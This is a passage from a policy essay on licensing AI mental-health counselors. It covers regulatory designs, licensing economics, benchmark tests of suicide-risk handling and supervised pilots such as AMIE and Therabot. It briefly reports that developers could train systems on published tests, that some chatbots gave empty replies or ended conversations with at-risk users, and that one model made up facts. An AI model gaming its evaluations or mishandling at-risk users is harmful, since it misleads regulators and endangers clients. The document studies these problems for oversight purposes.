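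A counseling version would also have to choose a profession to compare the system with. Bressman and colleagues would have medical boards handle discipline, but those boards don't handle complaints about counselors. In California, even counselors and clinical psychologists answer to different boards. Cicero requires licensees at L2 and L3 to have a medical director, who must be a physician but can have any specialty. Cicero's January version reserved one of eleven board seats for a psychologist, but the August version dropped that seat. A counseling version would need mental health clinicians both in the director role and on the board.

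Some state bills already contain provisions that such a version could use. *Governing AI in Mental Health*, a review of state legislation, describes proposals in Oklahoma, Texas, Rhode Island and Massachusetts for real-time professional supervision or continuous monitoring of mental health AI. Real-time supervision might be affordable during a small pilot, but at full scale it would bring back the bottleneck that Bergman wants to remove.

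### Who would answer for the system, and who could judge it

JAMA Internal Medicine published Bressman's proposal alongside an editorial, *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*. In it, Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) called the proposal "a clever thought experiment" and liked its flexibility, but thought it left critical details open. They expected that a central regulator would still have to assess each model's potential for harm before anyone used it. They also asked who would take responsibility for a model's decisions, and whether medical boards could develop the necessary expertise in AI.

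Cicero's act assigns responsibility most clearly. The licensed company owes the patient a professional duty, and it must carry malpractice insurance and name an official who can be served with legal papers. Bressman and colleagues would instead divide liability according to how independently the model works. But revoking a company's license is less final than revoking a counselor's, because the owners can form a new company. The act requires criminal background checks on anyone who owns 10 percent or more, and these wouldn't necessarily reveal that a previous company had its license revoked.

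The federal designs have the advantage in expertise, because one well-funded office could hire engineers and clinicians whom 50 state boards would have to compete for. Cicero's January version suggested $500,000 to set up a state board, which would pay for only a few specialists, and the August version gives the final decision to an official who oversees many occupations. Such an office would struggle to meet a 90-day deadline. But state medical boards may be getting more involved. Their national federation called in December 2026 for tighter oversight of AI that diagnoses patients or renews prescriptions, according to *Medical boards group calls for tighter oversight, accountability for autonomous clinical AI* (Landi, 2026).

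### Device review as the alternative

*From Software to Practitioner* (Dattani, 2025) summarizes three reasons from Bressman's viewpoint for adding a second system to the FDA's existing review of medical software. Device review is designed for products that stay much the same, whereas developers update generative models often. It is also designed for products with a narrow stated use, but one model might read scans, adjust doses and counsel patients. Finally, it is designed for products with a single manufacturer, but one company may have built the model and others extended it.

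The second reason is weaker for AI counselors than for general medical AI. A company can state a fairly narrow use, such as treating mild depression in adults, and run a trial to test whether the product helps. A regulator would learn more about the benefit from a trial with a comparison group than from a supervisor's approval of individual conversations, since clients often improve without treatment. Rittenberg and colleagues likewise thought existing rules could handle many single-purpose applications.

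The better argument for licensing is that AI systems get updated. A trial result applies to the version tested, which the company may have replaced before the results come out. A license can require continuing checks as the system changes. Licensing could also be combined with FDA review, as in the Healthy Technology Act, which requires permission from both the FDA and a state. Cicero's Class A is meant to avoid FDA regulation by defining the service as professional practice. This may not work, because a state can't change the federal definition of a device, and Cicero's act says it doesn't authorize violations of federal law.

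### Who would control the licensing body

Licensing boards often include members of the profession they regulate, who may gain from keeping competitors out. In June 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA) adopted the principle that AI should be an assistive tool and "not an autonomous decision-maker." The AMA's later article *Who can be licensed as a physician?* answers "Not AI." If physicians or therapists controlled the license for AI, they could set a standard that no system would meet.

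Cicero tries to prevent this with a voting requirement. A rule that materially restricts what licensed AI may do, or makes it materially harder to enter the market, needs a two-thirds vote of the board and written findings, backed by substantial evidence, that patients are at risk and that no milder rule would work. In the August version, two-thirds is six of nine votes. The four licensed clinicians and the one public member have five, so such a rule would also need the vote of at least one of the other four members, who have expertise in fields such as health technology, AI or patient safety.

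These four could be independent safety researchers or investors in the companies that the board oversees, since the act contains no conflict-of-interest rule of its own. The governor may dismiss any member at will. *Unleashing Clinical AI*, the Cicero Institute's pitch to companies, promises entrepreneurs protection from the "turf wars" of established professions and investors legal certainty. It doesn't mention the opposite risk, that AI companies could capture the board. Bressman fears something similar from state experiments, in which companies "define their own benchmarks" and then persuade regulators to accept them.

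Separating testing from licensing decisions would be safer. An independent body, with neither therapists nor developers in the majority, could write the tests and publish the results before anyone voted on a license. Loosening a rule could require the same evidence as tightening one. Under Cicero's act, a proposal to let an AI counselor see suicidal clients without supervision would need less support than a proposal to stop it.

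### Does licensing improve quality, or only raise prices?

Economists have studied licensing for decades, mostly by comparing states with stricter and looser rules. A White House review of this research, *Occupational Licensing: A Framework for Policymakers* (2015), concluded that stricter licensing usually raised prices and that most studies found no improvement in quality. *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2020) found that customers who hired people for home repairs and improvements through a large online platform paid more where licensing was stricter but were no more satisfied.

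*Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements* (Kleiner, Marier and colleagues, 2016) found that a routine checkup for a child cost 3 to 16 percent more in states that limited what nurse practitioners could do without a physician. It found no difference in infant mortality or malpractice premiums. But infant deaths are rare and have many causes, so the study could have missed a small effect on the quality of care.

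The best evidence for licensing comes from midwives in the early twentieth century. In *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health*, Anderson, Brown and colleagues (2020) compared American states and cities that began to license midwives at different times between 1900 and 1940, and estimated that licensing cut maternal deaths by roughly 7 percent. Some midwives had little training before these laws, so even a basic requirement could save lives. Nurse practitioners already had advanced degrees and licenses, so further restrictions had less to improve.

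None of these studies included counselors, but AI counselors today resemble the midwives of 1900 in some ways, since most face no entry requirement. A first standard that removed the worst products might do considerable good. The research gives much less reason to expect any benefit from a third or fourth year of supervision.

Licensing AI would probably affect prices differently from licensing people. Licensing makes human services more expensive partly because it limits how many people can offer them. A licensed AI system can serve any number of clients, so licensing need not make sessions scarce, but it might reduce the number of companies offering them. A long pilot with paid clinicians costs a start-up about as much as it costs Google, and the start-up has far fewer users to spread the cost over. If each new version needed its own pilot, small companies might delay improvements or leave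 the market, and the remaining companies could charge more.

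## Tests before the first client

Tests cost far less than a supervised pilot, so a regulator would want to use them to reject the worst AI counselors before any client sees one. The professions use written exams, which ask candidates about cases, and performance tests, in which candidates deal with someone playing a patient. AI systems can take both, but a written exam reveals much less about software than about a person.

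### What a written exam samples

No exam can cover every situation a practitioner will meet. *Context Matching is not Reasoning* explains of medical licensing that examiners accept a small sample of questions because people who have learned something can usually apply it. A person who answers well probably also has ordinary judgment that the exam didn't test. An exam for counselors doesn't need to ask whether to respond when a client starts crying, because almost any adult would.

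Written exams measure only part of the job, even for people. *Measuring medical students' professional competencies in a problem-based curriculum* found a moderate correlation (0.46) between students' written scores and ratings of their cognitive skills, but none with ratings of their professionalism or of their interpersonal skills, which are a large part of a counselor's work.

Poor exam results are still a useful warning sign. In Britain, doctors who did badly in two postgraduate exams were more likely to face sanctions later, according to *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance*. The same article describes a 2014 American study of physicians trained abroad, in which those with lower scores on the US Medical Licensing Examination had higher patient death rates a decade later. But an exam can't explain much of what happens to patients. *Are Physicians'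 USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?* attributed only 5 percent of the variation in hospital patients' risk of dying to differences between physicians, and 12 percent to differences between hospitals.

### Knowledge without judgment

A language model can have a practitioner's knowledge without the judgment that usually comes with it in a person. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), volunteers consulted three models from 2024 about invented medical problems. Two volunteers described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, a model gave a volunteer in Britain part of an American phone number and then recommended calling the Australian emergency line.

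Newer systems also have odd gaps. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on conversations about suicide and self-harm, and one of them returned an empty reply in 7.5 percent of cases. This happened in 34.2 percent of the conversations in which a user's distress was escalating, but in only 0.8 percent of those in which a user was planning suicide. A trainee on the first day of a practicum would know to respond to an agitated client. A safety filter probably caused the empty replies, and a written exam of the model would not test that filter.

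Errors can also accumulate over a case. Exams usually mark each question separately, which can overstate how well a model handles a whole case, according to *Large Language Model Performance on Multistep Clinical Cases*. If a model gets each decision right 90 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it will get five in a row right only 59 percent of the time.

Safavi-Naini, Meftah and colleagues (2026) argue in *Grounding Clinical AI Competency in Human Cognition Through the Clinical World Model* that success with one combination of condition, task, setting and role is minimal evidence of success with another, and they count billions of such combinations. The argument is theoretical, and if it were strictly true, no affordable set of tests could justify a license. It still supports testing the particular services that a license would permit. A regulator shouldn't assume, for example,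 that a system that is good with anxious adults will be good with suicidal teenagers.

### The dispute over exams

Bergman and Bressman both want AI to pass exams, but they disagree about which ones. Bergman and colleagues would require AI to match the median human candidate on the medical licensing exams and then do supervised work. Bressman considers such exams no longer meaningful. He objects to reusing an exam written for people and wants tests designed around the typical failures of language models. His 2025 plan with colleagues includes "AI national board examinations" for each predefined competency, according to Penn LDI.

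Whether to include a human exam at all is still disputed. It would exclude some weak systems. In *Context Matching is not Reasoning*, every large model reached the 60 percent that human candidates need to pass, but several small ones did not, and a cheap counseling app might well run on a small model. But the exam can't do much to separate the better systems. OpenAI's o1-preview, which newer models have long since overtaken, scored 96 percent on questions drawn from the US licensing exam, according to *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models*. A published pass could also mislead clients, who would reasonably assume it meant the same for software as for a doctor. The exam seems acceptable as a minimum requirement, provided nobody treats it as evidence that a system is ready to see clients.

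### Actors, scripts and AI-played clients

Medical schools also test candidates at a series of stations, where actors play patients from a set scenario and an examiner scores what the candidate does. This format can test whether a candidate notices a suicide risk without being prompted, because the actor can begin by complaining only of poor sleep. A written question about suicide risk would already reveal the issue.

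*AI-simulated clinical consultations* notes that actors are expensive to recruit, train and schedule. Elhilali, Ngo and colleagues (2025) write in *Large Language Model–Based Patient Simulation to Foster Communication Skills* that actors also can't represent the full range of patients. These limits matter more for AI counselors, because a regulator might want hundreds of conversations with each version.

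Researchers therefore replace the actor with a text-based simulated client. Sometimes clinicians write the client's messages in advance, so every system gets the same messages, but the client can't react to what the system writes. Alternatively, a second AI model plays the client from a written profile. It can react, but it may stray from the profile. Clinicians then score the conversations against a rubric, a list of things that a good response should or shouldn't do. To save time, they usually score only a sample and check whether an AI judge gives the same scores.

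### What three evaluations found

Scienceline's *Mental health chatbots struggle with suicide warning signs, study finds* (2026) reports that in 2025 researchers sent suicidal messages to 29 chatbots, 24 of them made for mental health, and found their responses inadequate. The best models now do much better, though the size of the improvement depends on the rubric used to score them.

Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, checked the scoring of VERA-MH, a suicide risk test for chatbots developed by the mental health company Spring Health. In the most common serious failure, which the AI judge found in half of the conversations, the chatbot did not establish whether the client was having suicidal thoughts or was currently unsafe.

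*K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) covered more models and more kinds of danger, in conversations of up to 20 turns. Clients could reveal a risk gradually or have several at once. Nearly every configuration (a model with particular instructions and settings) was supportive and recognized that something was wrong, but configurations differed much more in whether they asked the questions needed to understand the danger. Scores for this skill, called risk exploration, ranged from 22.1 to 93.1 out of 100 and averaged 79.9.

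DistressBench used shorter conversations and a separate rubric for each one. Even when a model met every rubric requirement for recognizing the crisis, it missed at least one required step toward getting help in 35.3 percent of conversations. Most of these replies were incomplete but still of some use. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of the conversations and found that 5.5 percent offered no route to human help.

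| | VERA-MH validation | K-Bench | DistressBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated clients | AI-played, from 10 profiles | AI-played, from 200 case descriptions | Messages written in advance by clinicians |
| Length | Up to 20 turns | Up to 20 turns | One to five client messages, usually one or three |
| Conversations | 90 in total | 200 per configuration | 718 per model |
| Systems tested | GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro | 33 models in 125 configurations | 25 models |
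| Clinicians' check | Three of six clinicians rated each of the 90 conversations | At least three ratings for each of 151 conversations | Three clinicians rated replies in 75 conversations |
| Agreement between clinicians | 0.77, corrected for chance | 89.4 percent, not corrected | 0.64, corrected for chance |
| AI judge's agreement with the clinicians' majority or consensus | 0.81, corrected for chance | 94.2 percent, not corrected | 0.82, corrected for chance |
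| Main scores | 24 percent of clinicians' ratings were "high potential for harm" | Handling of risk: 52.4 to 96.1 out of 100; best was Claude Fable 5 | Best 88.4 percent (Muse Spark 1.2); median 71.4 percent |

A regulator who set the passing mark at 90 would approve the leading systems on K-Bench's risk score and reject every system on DistressBench. Part of the difference comes from the rubrics. DistressBench scores only the final reply, so a model that gave a crisis number earlier and didn't repeat it can lose points. It also favors long answers, which have more chances to satisfy a criterion but which a person in crisis might not read. Its top model wrote replies with a median of 747 words, more than twice the typical length, and adjusting for length moved it from first place to seventh.

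An average can also hide the most important weakness. On K-Bench, the lowest overall score was 81.2, but the lowest score for handling risk was 52.4. A license should require a passing score on each safety skill, so that kindness can't make up for a failure to ask about suicide.

The tests also have to cover the exact version that clients will use. Vowels and colleagues compared 61 pairs of configurations that differed only in whether the model had instructions to act therapeutically. The instructions improved the handling of risk in 24 pairs and worsened it in 37. A model therefore needs to be tested again after it is given such instructions.

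### How far to trust the scores

Clinicians sometimes disagree sharply about what counts as safe. In a study by Bentley and colleagues, agreement between clinicians was good by the usual standards, at 0.77 on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. But in the most common type of disagreement, one clinician saw best practice where the other saw a high potential for harm. On K-Bench, pairs of clinicians chose the same severity for a client's suicide risk only 65.7 percent of the time. A regulator can't fairly fail a system for misjudging urgency by one level if qualified clinicians do the same.

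The AI judges agreed with the clinicians' consensus more closely than individual clinicians agreed with each other. That doesn't show that they are better than clinicians, because a consensus removes some of each person's mistakes. The four judges that Bentley and colleagues tested also missed between 15 and 23 percent of the cases that the consensus rated as having a high potential for harm. If a license depended on the result, clinicians should read a sample of the conversations the AI judge passed.

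Developers could also train their systems on the test. Spring Health publishes the code, rubric and client profiles of VERA-MH, which lets outsiders check the test but also lets developers prepare for it. K-Bench keeps its cases private, and DistressBench holds back half. A licensing test would need secret cases that its administrators regularly replace. Bentley and colleagues themselves warn against using VERA-MH as a comprehensive certification.

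### One client, from first message to score

Suppose a simulated client is a 58-year-old man who has lost his job. He first asks for help sleeping. Over the next few messages he mentions that he has given his dog to his sister and put his papers in order so nobody else has to. Then he writes that his family will be fine once things settle down. He never mentions suicide, and each remark could be innocent.

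*VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes how the current version of that test would score the conversation. An AI judge answers up to 35 questions, most of them yes or no, about five aspects of the chatbot's behavior. It checks for the most serious failures first, and one serious failure in any aspect determines the rating for that aspect.

A chatbot that kept offering sleep tips would fail on risk detection. One that noticed the hints would also have to ask a clear question, such as whether he was thinking about killing himself. "You're not thinking of doing anything silly, are you?" would fail because it invites him to say no. If he said yes, the chatbot should name a crisis service, encourage him to contact professionals and people close to him, and address whatever was keeping him from doing so. It should also be warm without agreeing that his family would be fine without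 him, and remind him that it is an AI.

But suppose he says no, he's just tired. Insel described this kind of denial as common among people who die by suicide, and an experienced counselor would probably still ask about the dog. Belli and colleagues explain that when a client denies suicidal thoughts, the judge can mark guidance to human care as "not relevant." The chatbot might then not be scored on that skill with the kind of client who most needs it.

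K-Bench suits this client better because it scores how thoroughly the system explores the risk. But it still stops after 20 turns and doesn't penalize a system for steps the conversation never reached. A system could spend so long on his job and his sleep that it never got to a safety plan, and it would lose no points.

Timing is also hard to score. Asking about suicide right after the message about the dog is better than asking three messages later, but a rating of the whole conversation may not distinguish the two. Rein and colleagues had clinicians label the safety of each turn but dropped the measure because the clinicians' agreement was barely better than chance.

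A rubric that mainly checks for a crisis number could also reward a chatbot for ending the conversation. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, 2025), 43 therapists and trainees assessed OLMo-2-32b, an open model. As users gave more signs of risk, the model became less likely to invite them to keep talking. The man in the example might take that as confirmation that he was a burden.

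Finally, the simulated man may not behave as intended. In the study by Bentley and colleagues, clinicians' ratings of how openly a client disclosed risk matched the profile only 36.5 percent of the time. An AI model told to play a guarded man might announce his plans in the second message. Messages written in advance would keep him guarded, but he would then give the same answer whether or not the chatbot had asked the question.

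### Do test scores predict results with real people?

The strongest reason to doubt these tests is an experiment by Bean and colleagues in which 1,298 British adults had to work out what was wrong in a medical scenario and what care they needed. When three AI models were given the full scenario, they named a relevant condition 94.9 percent of the time. People who consulted the same models named one less than 34.5 percent of the time, which was worse than people who used a search engine or any other method they chose. Many of those consulting the models left out important details, and some ignored correct suggestions.

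Neither exam questions nor simulated patients reliably predicted how well people would do when using the models. Models scored above 80 percent on exam questions about some of the same conditions for which their users scored below 20 percent. Bean and colleagues then replaced the volunteers with patients played by AI, who chose the right level of care 57.3 percent of the time, compared with about 43 percent for people. The simulated results only weakly predicted which scenarios people would get right, and they did not predict people's success at naming conditions at all.

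The volunteers were also acting, the models were from 2024, and the task was medical. Today's models may draw out missing details much better. But counseling clients often leave out the most important facts on purpose, so AI-played clients could mislead a regulator at least as badly there. Vowels and colleagues found that their simulated clients' language resembled that of 50 real conversations with an AI counselor. However, those conversations excluded anyone at risk, so the comparison can't show that the simulated suicidal clients were realistic.

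Tests can also make a system look worse than it is in use. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for Slingshot, ran Ash through published safety tests in *Beyond Simulations* and compared the results with the review of real conversations described earlier. On one set of suicide-related questions, Ash gave a direct answer, which they counted as a failure, 11.3 percent of the time. In real use, Ash left out crisis information after a mention of self-harm in only three conversations, or 0.38 percent of those an AI judge had flagged as possibly risky.

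The two rates aren't directly comparable because the test questions were much more dangerous than typical messages and the tests left out Ash's separate safety filter. A direct answer also isn't always a failure, since some of the questions only asked for advice for someone with suicidal thoughts. The real-world figure is a minimum, because clinicians read only conversations that the judge had flagged and the filter had missed. The figure also doesn't show whether anyone who received a crisis number called it.

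None of the three evaluations measured whether clients got better. *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026) describes a method in which AI-simulated patients fill in clinical questionnaires about their own progress. The answers could help developers compare versions of an AI counselor, but a model produces them by predicting how a patient would feel, so they are not evidence that any real patient recovered.

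Bean and colleagues recommend testing with a diverse group of real users before release. For an AI counselor, people could play clients, as actors play patients in medical exams, and some could hide what was wrong until the system asked the right question. This would be slower and more expensive than using AI-played clients, so it would make sense to reserve it for systems that had already passed the automated tests. Finding out whether the system relieves depression would still require a trial with real clients.

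## Supervised practice

An AI counselor that did well with simulated clients would still have to show that it can work with real ones. Trainee counselors do this under a supervisor, who protects their current clients, teaches the trainees, and gives the licensing board evidence about whether they can work alone. Supervising an AI counselor could protect clients and produce evidence without teaching the AI anything. A supervisor's comment can change how a trainee treats the next client, but it changes an AI counselor only if a developer acts on it.

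### A supervised week

Suppose an associate counselor in California holds 25 sessions this week at one clinic and meets the supervisor alone for the required two hours.

The supervisor might watch one session live by video, since only live supervision can correct a mistake before the client leaves. *The effects of clinical supervision on supervisees and patient outcomes in psychotherapy* (Schreyer, Leithner and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called "bug-in-the-eye," in which the supervisor types comments onto a screen that only the therapist can see. If the client says he is "done with everything," the supervisor can type "ask what he means."

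The associate brings a recording of another session. The associate and supervisor listen to a few minutes in which a client mentions her brother's death and the associate changes the subject. They discuss why that happened and practice a better response, which the associate may use with the client next week if she comes back.

A supervisor who watches or listens to two of an associate's 25 sessions knows the other 23 only from the associate's notes and account. The associate will probably raise the sessions that felt difficult, so one that went badly without the associate noticing may never come up. The supervisor is still responsible for all 25, and would be even without observing any of them.

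### Does supervision help clients?

It is hard to show that supervision helps clients get better. Schreyer and colleagues screened more than 15,000 titles and found 32 studies that measured outcomes before and after supervision. They could pool 13 of these, and only seven trials contributed to the estimate for clients' symptoms.

In those trials, clients whose therapists received the supervision under study improved slightly more than clients in the comparison groups, by 0.24 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.00 to 0.48), which just missed statistical significance. Therapists in some comparison groups received another form of supervision, which would shrink the difference. But when Schreyer and colleagues looked only at comparisons with no supervision, the effect on symptoms was about the same size and still not significant.

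The effects on therapists looked larger. Compared with no supervision, supervision raised therapists' competence by 0.95 standard deviations and strengthened the therapeutic alliance, the working bond between client and therapist, by 1.12. Both results were statistically significant, though each rests on only three or four comparisons. Better skills may do little for symptoms, and an earlier meta-analysis that Schreyer and colleagues cite found almost no link between a therapist's competence and clients' results. The studies were also short, with an average of about nine supervision sessions over 13 weeks, whereas California requires 104 weeks. Schreyer and colleagues rated the certainty of all these findings as very low.

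It is also unclear whether supervisors need to see the work themselves. Trials comparing forms of supervision, such as live comments versus later discussion of a video, found little difference on average, but they were too small to rule out a substantial one. In one trial, therapists who played recordings during consultations got about the same results as therapists who had no consultation, possibly because listening left less time for discussion.

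Two studies found little evidence that therapists improve with experience, which makes long supervised periods harder to defend. Goldberg, Rousmaniere and colleagues (2016), in *Do psychotherapists improve with time and experience?*, followed 170 therapists and 6,591 clients at the counseling center of a large American university. They had nearly five years of data per therapist on average, and when they compared therapists with their own earlier results, they found no overall improvement. Germer, Weyrich and colleagues (2022), in *Does practice really make perfect?*, repeated the analysis with other therapists and found largely no association between experience and outcome.

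The therapists in the American study also had feedback. They could see scores from a questionnaire that clients filled in before each session, according to a summary by Goldberg and colleagues for the Society of Clinical Psychology. Another longitudinal study from 2016, in a setting with a clearer feedback system, suggested that therapists can improve. Making sure therapists use feedback may matter more than whether they receive it.

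None of this research tested whether California's 3,000 hours are better than 1,000 or 300. A trial with a few hundred clients is also far too small to show whether supervision prevents rare disasters such as suicide. The best reason to supervise newcomers is probably that a supervisor can catch dangerous mistakes, which is also a reason to supervise software.

### What changes when the trainee is software

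Rizzo, Mozgai and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Consensus Best Practices for the Safe, Ethical, and Effective Design*, found no consensus in the literature that conversational AI can do clinical work without human oversight. The panel gave expert opinion on a fast-moving technology, but few people would argue for letting an untested AI counselor see clients alone. It is harder to decide what the supervisor should do.

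Full transcripts make observation much easier, but nobody can read them all once the product becomes popular, so the supervisor has to choose a sample.

The volume of AI conversations also makes it harder for one person to answer for the work. A psychologist can take real responsibility for an associate's 25 sessions a week, but the same psychologist's signature on 10,000 AI conversations a week would mean very little. A regulator would therefore need to limit how many conversations one supervisor can cover, whatever the law later says about the supervisor's liability.

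An associate who mishandles a disclosure of abuse can also discuss it with the supervisor before seeing many similar clients, but an AI counselor with the same weakness could repeat the mistake with every client who makes a similar disclosure in a single day, so weekly meetings would be much too slow, at least at the start.

### Counting cases instead of hours

Hours are a reasonable measure of a person's practice because a person can see only one client or group at a time, but a software system can hold thousands of conversations at once. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI coach that clients of Grow Therapy, an American therapy company, use between sessions with their human therapists. The coach held 352,649 conversations in about ten months, or more than 1,100 a day. Even if each lasted only ten minutes, the coach would complete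 the 1,750 hours of direct counseling that California requires of an associate in about nine days.

Reviewers would learn little in those nine days about how the system handles the cases that matter most. If most users wanted to talk about exams or arguments with their partners, reviewers would keep seeing the same strengths and weaknesses. Stamatis and colleagues report that when clinicians reviewed 600 randomly chosen conversations with Slingshot's Ash, only six involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm. At that rate, a pilot with 1,000 conversations would include about ten such cases, and perhaps none in which the client was a teenager, had psychosis or at first denied being at risk.

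A license could instead require a case log. The log would list the kinds of clients the system had treated, their problems and the number of hard cases of each kind, and the license would set a minimum for each. The pilot would continue until the system had met the minimums, no matter how many easy conversations that took. The regulator would have to rely on simulated clients for dangers too rare to wait for, such as a client who describes a plan to kill someone else.

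The log should follow each client over time, because some hard cases can't be recognized from a single conversation. One Ash user had explained a private code in which shapes and symbols stood for suicidal thoughts and scars, and colors stood for the level of danger. When the user later mentioned only the symbols and colors, Ash's separate safety filter did not react. A clinician who read only that later conversation might also have missed the meaning, but one who had followed the client would have understood it.

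Reading conversations in isolation can also make a system look worse. One of the three self-harm conversations that Stamatis and colleagues counted as failures ended without a crisis number, but the user had received one seven days earlier and got one again three days later. The user also wrote that the urge to cut had gone away after talking with Ash. A supervisor could reasonably want the number in every such conversation and still judge the client's overall care good.

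### When should the supervisor read a reply?

A supervisor can approve each reply before the client sees it, read it soon afterward, or read a sample of conversations later.

| Time of review | Delay for the client | Clinicians' work | Harm it can prevent | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before sending | A wait for every reply | Every reply | The client never sees a bad reply that the supervisor catches | Google's AMIE, but only for its final message |
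| Soon after | None, unless the supervisor steps in | Every reply or every alert, day and night | The first bad reply gets through, but staff can correct it or stop the conversation | Alan's Mo, Therabot |
| Sampling | None | A small share of conversations | Mostly harm to later clients, if the developer fixes the problem | Grow Therapy's coach |

Clients get the most protection when a supervisor approves each reply before it is sent, but this rarely suits a live conversation. If each approval took one minute, a client would spend 20 minutes of a 20-turn conversation waiting. A client who has just typed "I don't want to be here anymore" shouldn't have to wait at all. Approval could work for treatment plans and for services that answer by letter or overnight message.

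A supervisor can review an AI's replies soon after they are sent, at least on a small scale. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes Mo, a medical chatbot from the telehealth company Alan. A general practitioner must rate each of Mo's replies within 15 minutes and can edit a reply or take over the conversation. Alan excludes high-risk conversations, but an AI counselor could do so only if the client revealed the risk at the start. If a crisis emerged later, 15 minutes could be too long to wait for a review.

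Grow Therapy uses software for the fastest checks. While one model writes the AI coach's reply, a second scans the client's message for signs of danger. If it finds a serious one, the product pauses the conversation, shows a crisis line and alerts the client's own therapist, who decides whether the client may use the coach again. Therapists can also read their clients' conversations with the coach and switch it off. This arrangement resembles ordinary supervision in that the person who gets the alert knows the client.

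Reviewers can find more poor conversations by targeting likely problems than by sampling purely at random. At Grow Therapy, another model scores every conversation, and clinicians concentrate on safety alerts, low scores and unusually long conversations. They also read some conversations at random to find what the scoring model misses. Scult and colleagues report that clinicians confirmed poor quality about four times as often in the flagged conversations as in the others. Three of the five authors work for Grow Therapy, and the other two advise it or collaborate with it on research.

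Scult and colleagues also argue that reviewing everything isn't feasible at scale, but it may be more feasible than they suggest. If a clinician could read a finished conversation in five minutes, reading all 352,649 would take about 29,000 hours, or roughly 17 clinicians working full-time for the ten months. A company with more than 25,000 therapists in its network could probably manage that, though the company behind a general-purpose chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could not. It seems reasonable to require clinicians to read every conversation during a pilot, when the regulator knows least about the system, and to move to sampling later.

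### A physician overseeing a diagnostic AI

The most detailed test of supervised AI comes from general medicine. Vedadi and colleagues, most of them at Google, studied a version of AMIE, the company's diagnostic AI. This version interviews patients but leaves any diagnosis or advice to a physician. It then writes a case note and a draft message to the patient. The physician reads both alongside the transcript, edits them, and either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

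Patient actors went through 60 scenarios by text chat. Each actor played the same scenario three times, once with AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The clinicians worked under AMIE's restrictions and wrote a note and a draft message. Experienced physicians then reviewed all the cases without knowing whether AI or a person had done the interview, and independent physicians judged the results.

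| | AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no individual medical advice during the interview | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Correct leading diagnosis, as scored by AI | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Supervisor approved the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Independent physicians rated the combined work favorably | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |
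| Supervisor's edits did not improve the diagnosis | 93.3% | 80.0% | 83.3% |

AMIE's results were better than the clinicians', and the supervisors needed about 40 percent less time than physicians had spent on full text consultations in an earlier study. But the supervision added little. The supervisors' edits improved AMIE's diagnoses in about 4 of the 60 scenarios and made them worse in 13. Some edits helped, for example with follow-up care, and the supervisors could generally correct facts that AMIE had made up. Still, the independent physicians thought the supervisors had failed to edit the patient message appropriately in 43.3 percent of cases.

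Vedadi and colleagues give several reasons for caution. The clinicians had no training in this unusual way of working, and text chat suited the AI better than it suited them. The supervisors were also new to the task and couldn't contact patients directly to clear up doubts. They and the independent physicians may have disagreed about what a good note looks like, so some of the "harmful" edits may have been only differences of opinion. The study also used actors in 60 invented scenarios, which don't represent a real clinic.

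The design also depends on separating the interview from the diagnosis. AMIE can safely finish the interview first because the diagnosis can wait for a physician's approval. Counseling mostly lacks this separation, since the conversation is a large part of the treatment. An AI counselor could use AMIE's method for an intake interview or a treatment plan, but not for responding when a client first talks about an assault.

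### How often did staff step in?

Trials of AI counselors come closer to supervised practice. The first published randomized trial of a generative AI system for mental health treatment tested Therabot, a chatbot from Dartmouth College. Participants had symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders, and those with access to Therabot improved more than the comparison group at four and eight weeks. Newsday (2025) reported that a human monitored every interaction and intervened if a reply was harmful or departed from evidence-based practice.

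*Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* (Heinz et al., 2025) reports that staff supervising the chatbot, Therabot, stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies, such as medical advice. Participants sent an average of 260 messages each, so staff let nearly all of the replies stand. The corrections are better evidence of what an unsupervised Therabot would have got wrong. The safety interventions don't necessarily reflect mistakes, since a human trainee would also call the supervisor when a client became suicidal.

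Later studies mostly relied on software to alert the staff:

| Study | Monitoring | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (2025), a pilot of Ash | Clinicians read the flagged sessions and checked 1,200 others at random | The filter flagged 76 of 7,493 sessions, and Ash had directed all 76 users to suitable help; the random check found no missed crises |
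| *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* | Staff reviewed every alert within two hours | 8 percent of participants triggered an alert; none needed a call from staff under the study's criteria |
| *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care*, a pilot of a chatbot for cognitive behavioral therapy | Therapists could follow the exchanges and receive alerts | No alerts |

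These figures don't show that the newer systems are safer than Therabot. Counts of alerts can't be compared directly with counts of interventions, and staff who read only flagged sessions have fewer chances to notice an ordinary bad reply. The studies also enrolled different people. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, a review, found that such studies varied considerably in how fully they reported their safety measures. A regulator would need every pilot to count the same things, including corrections unrelated to a crisis.

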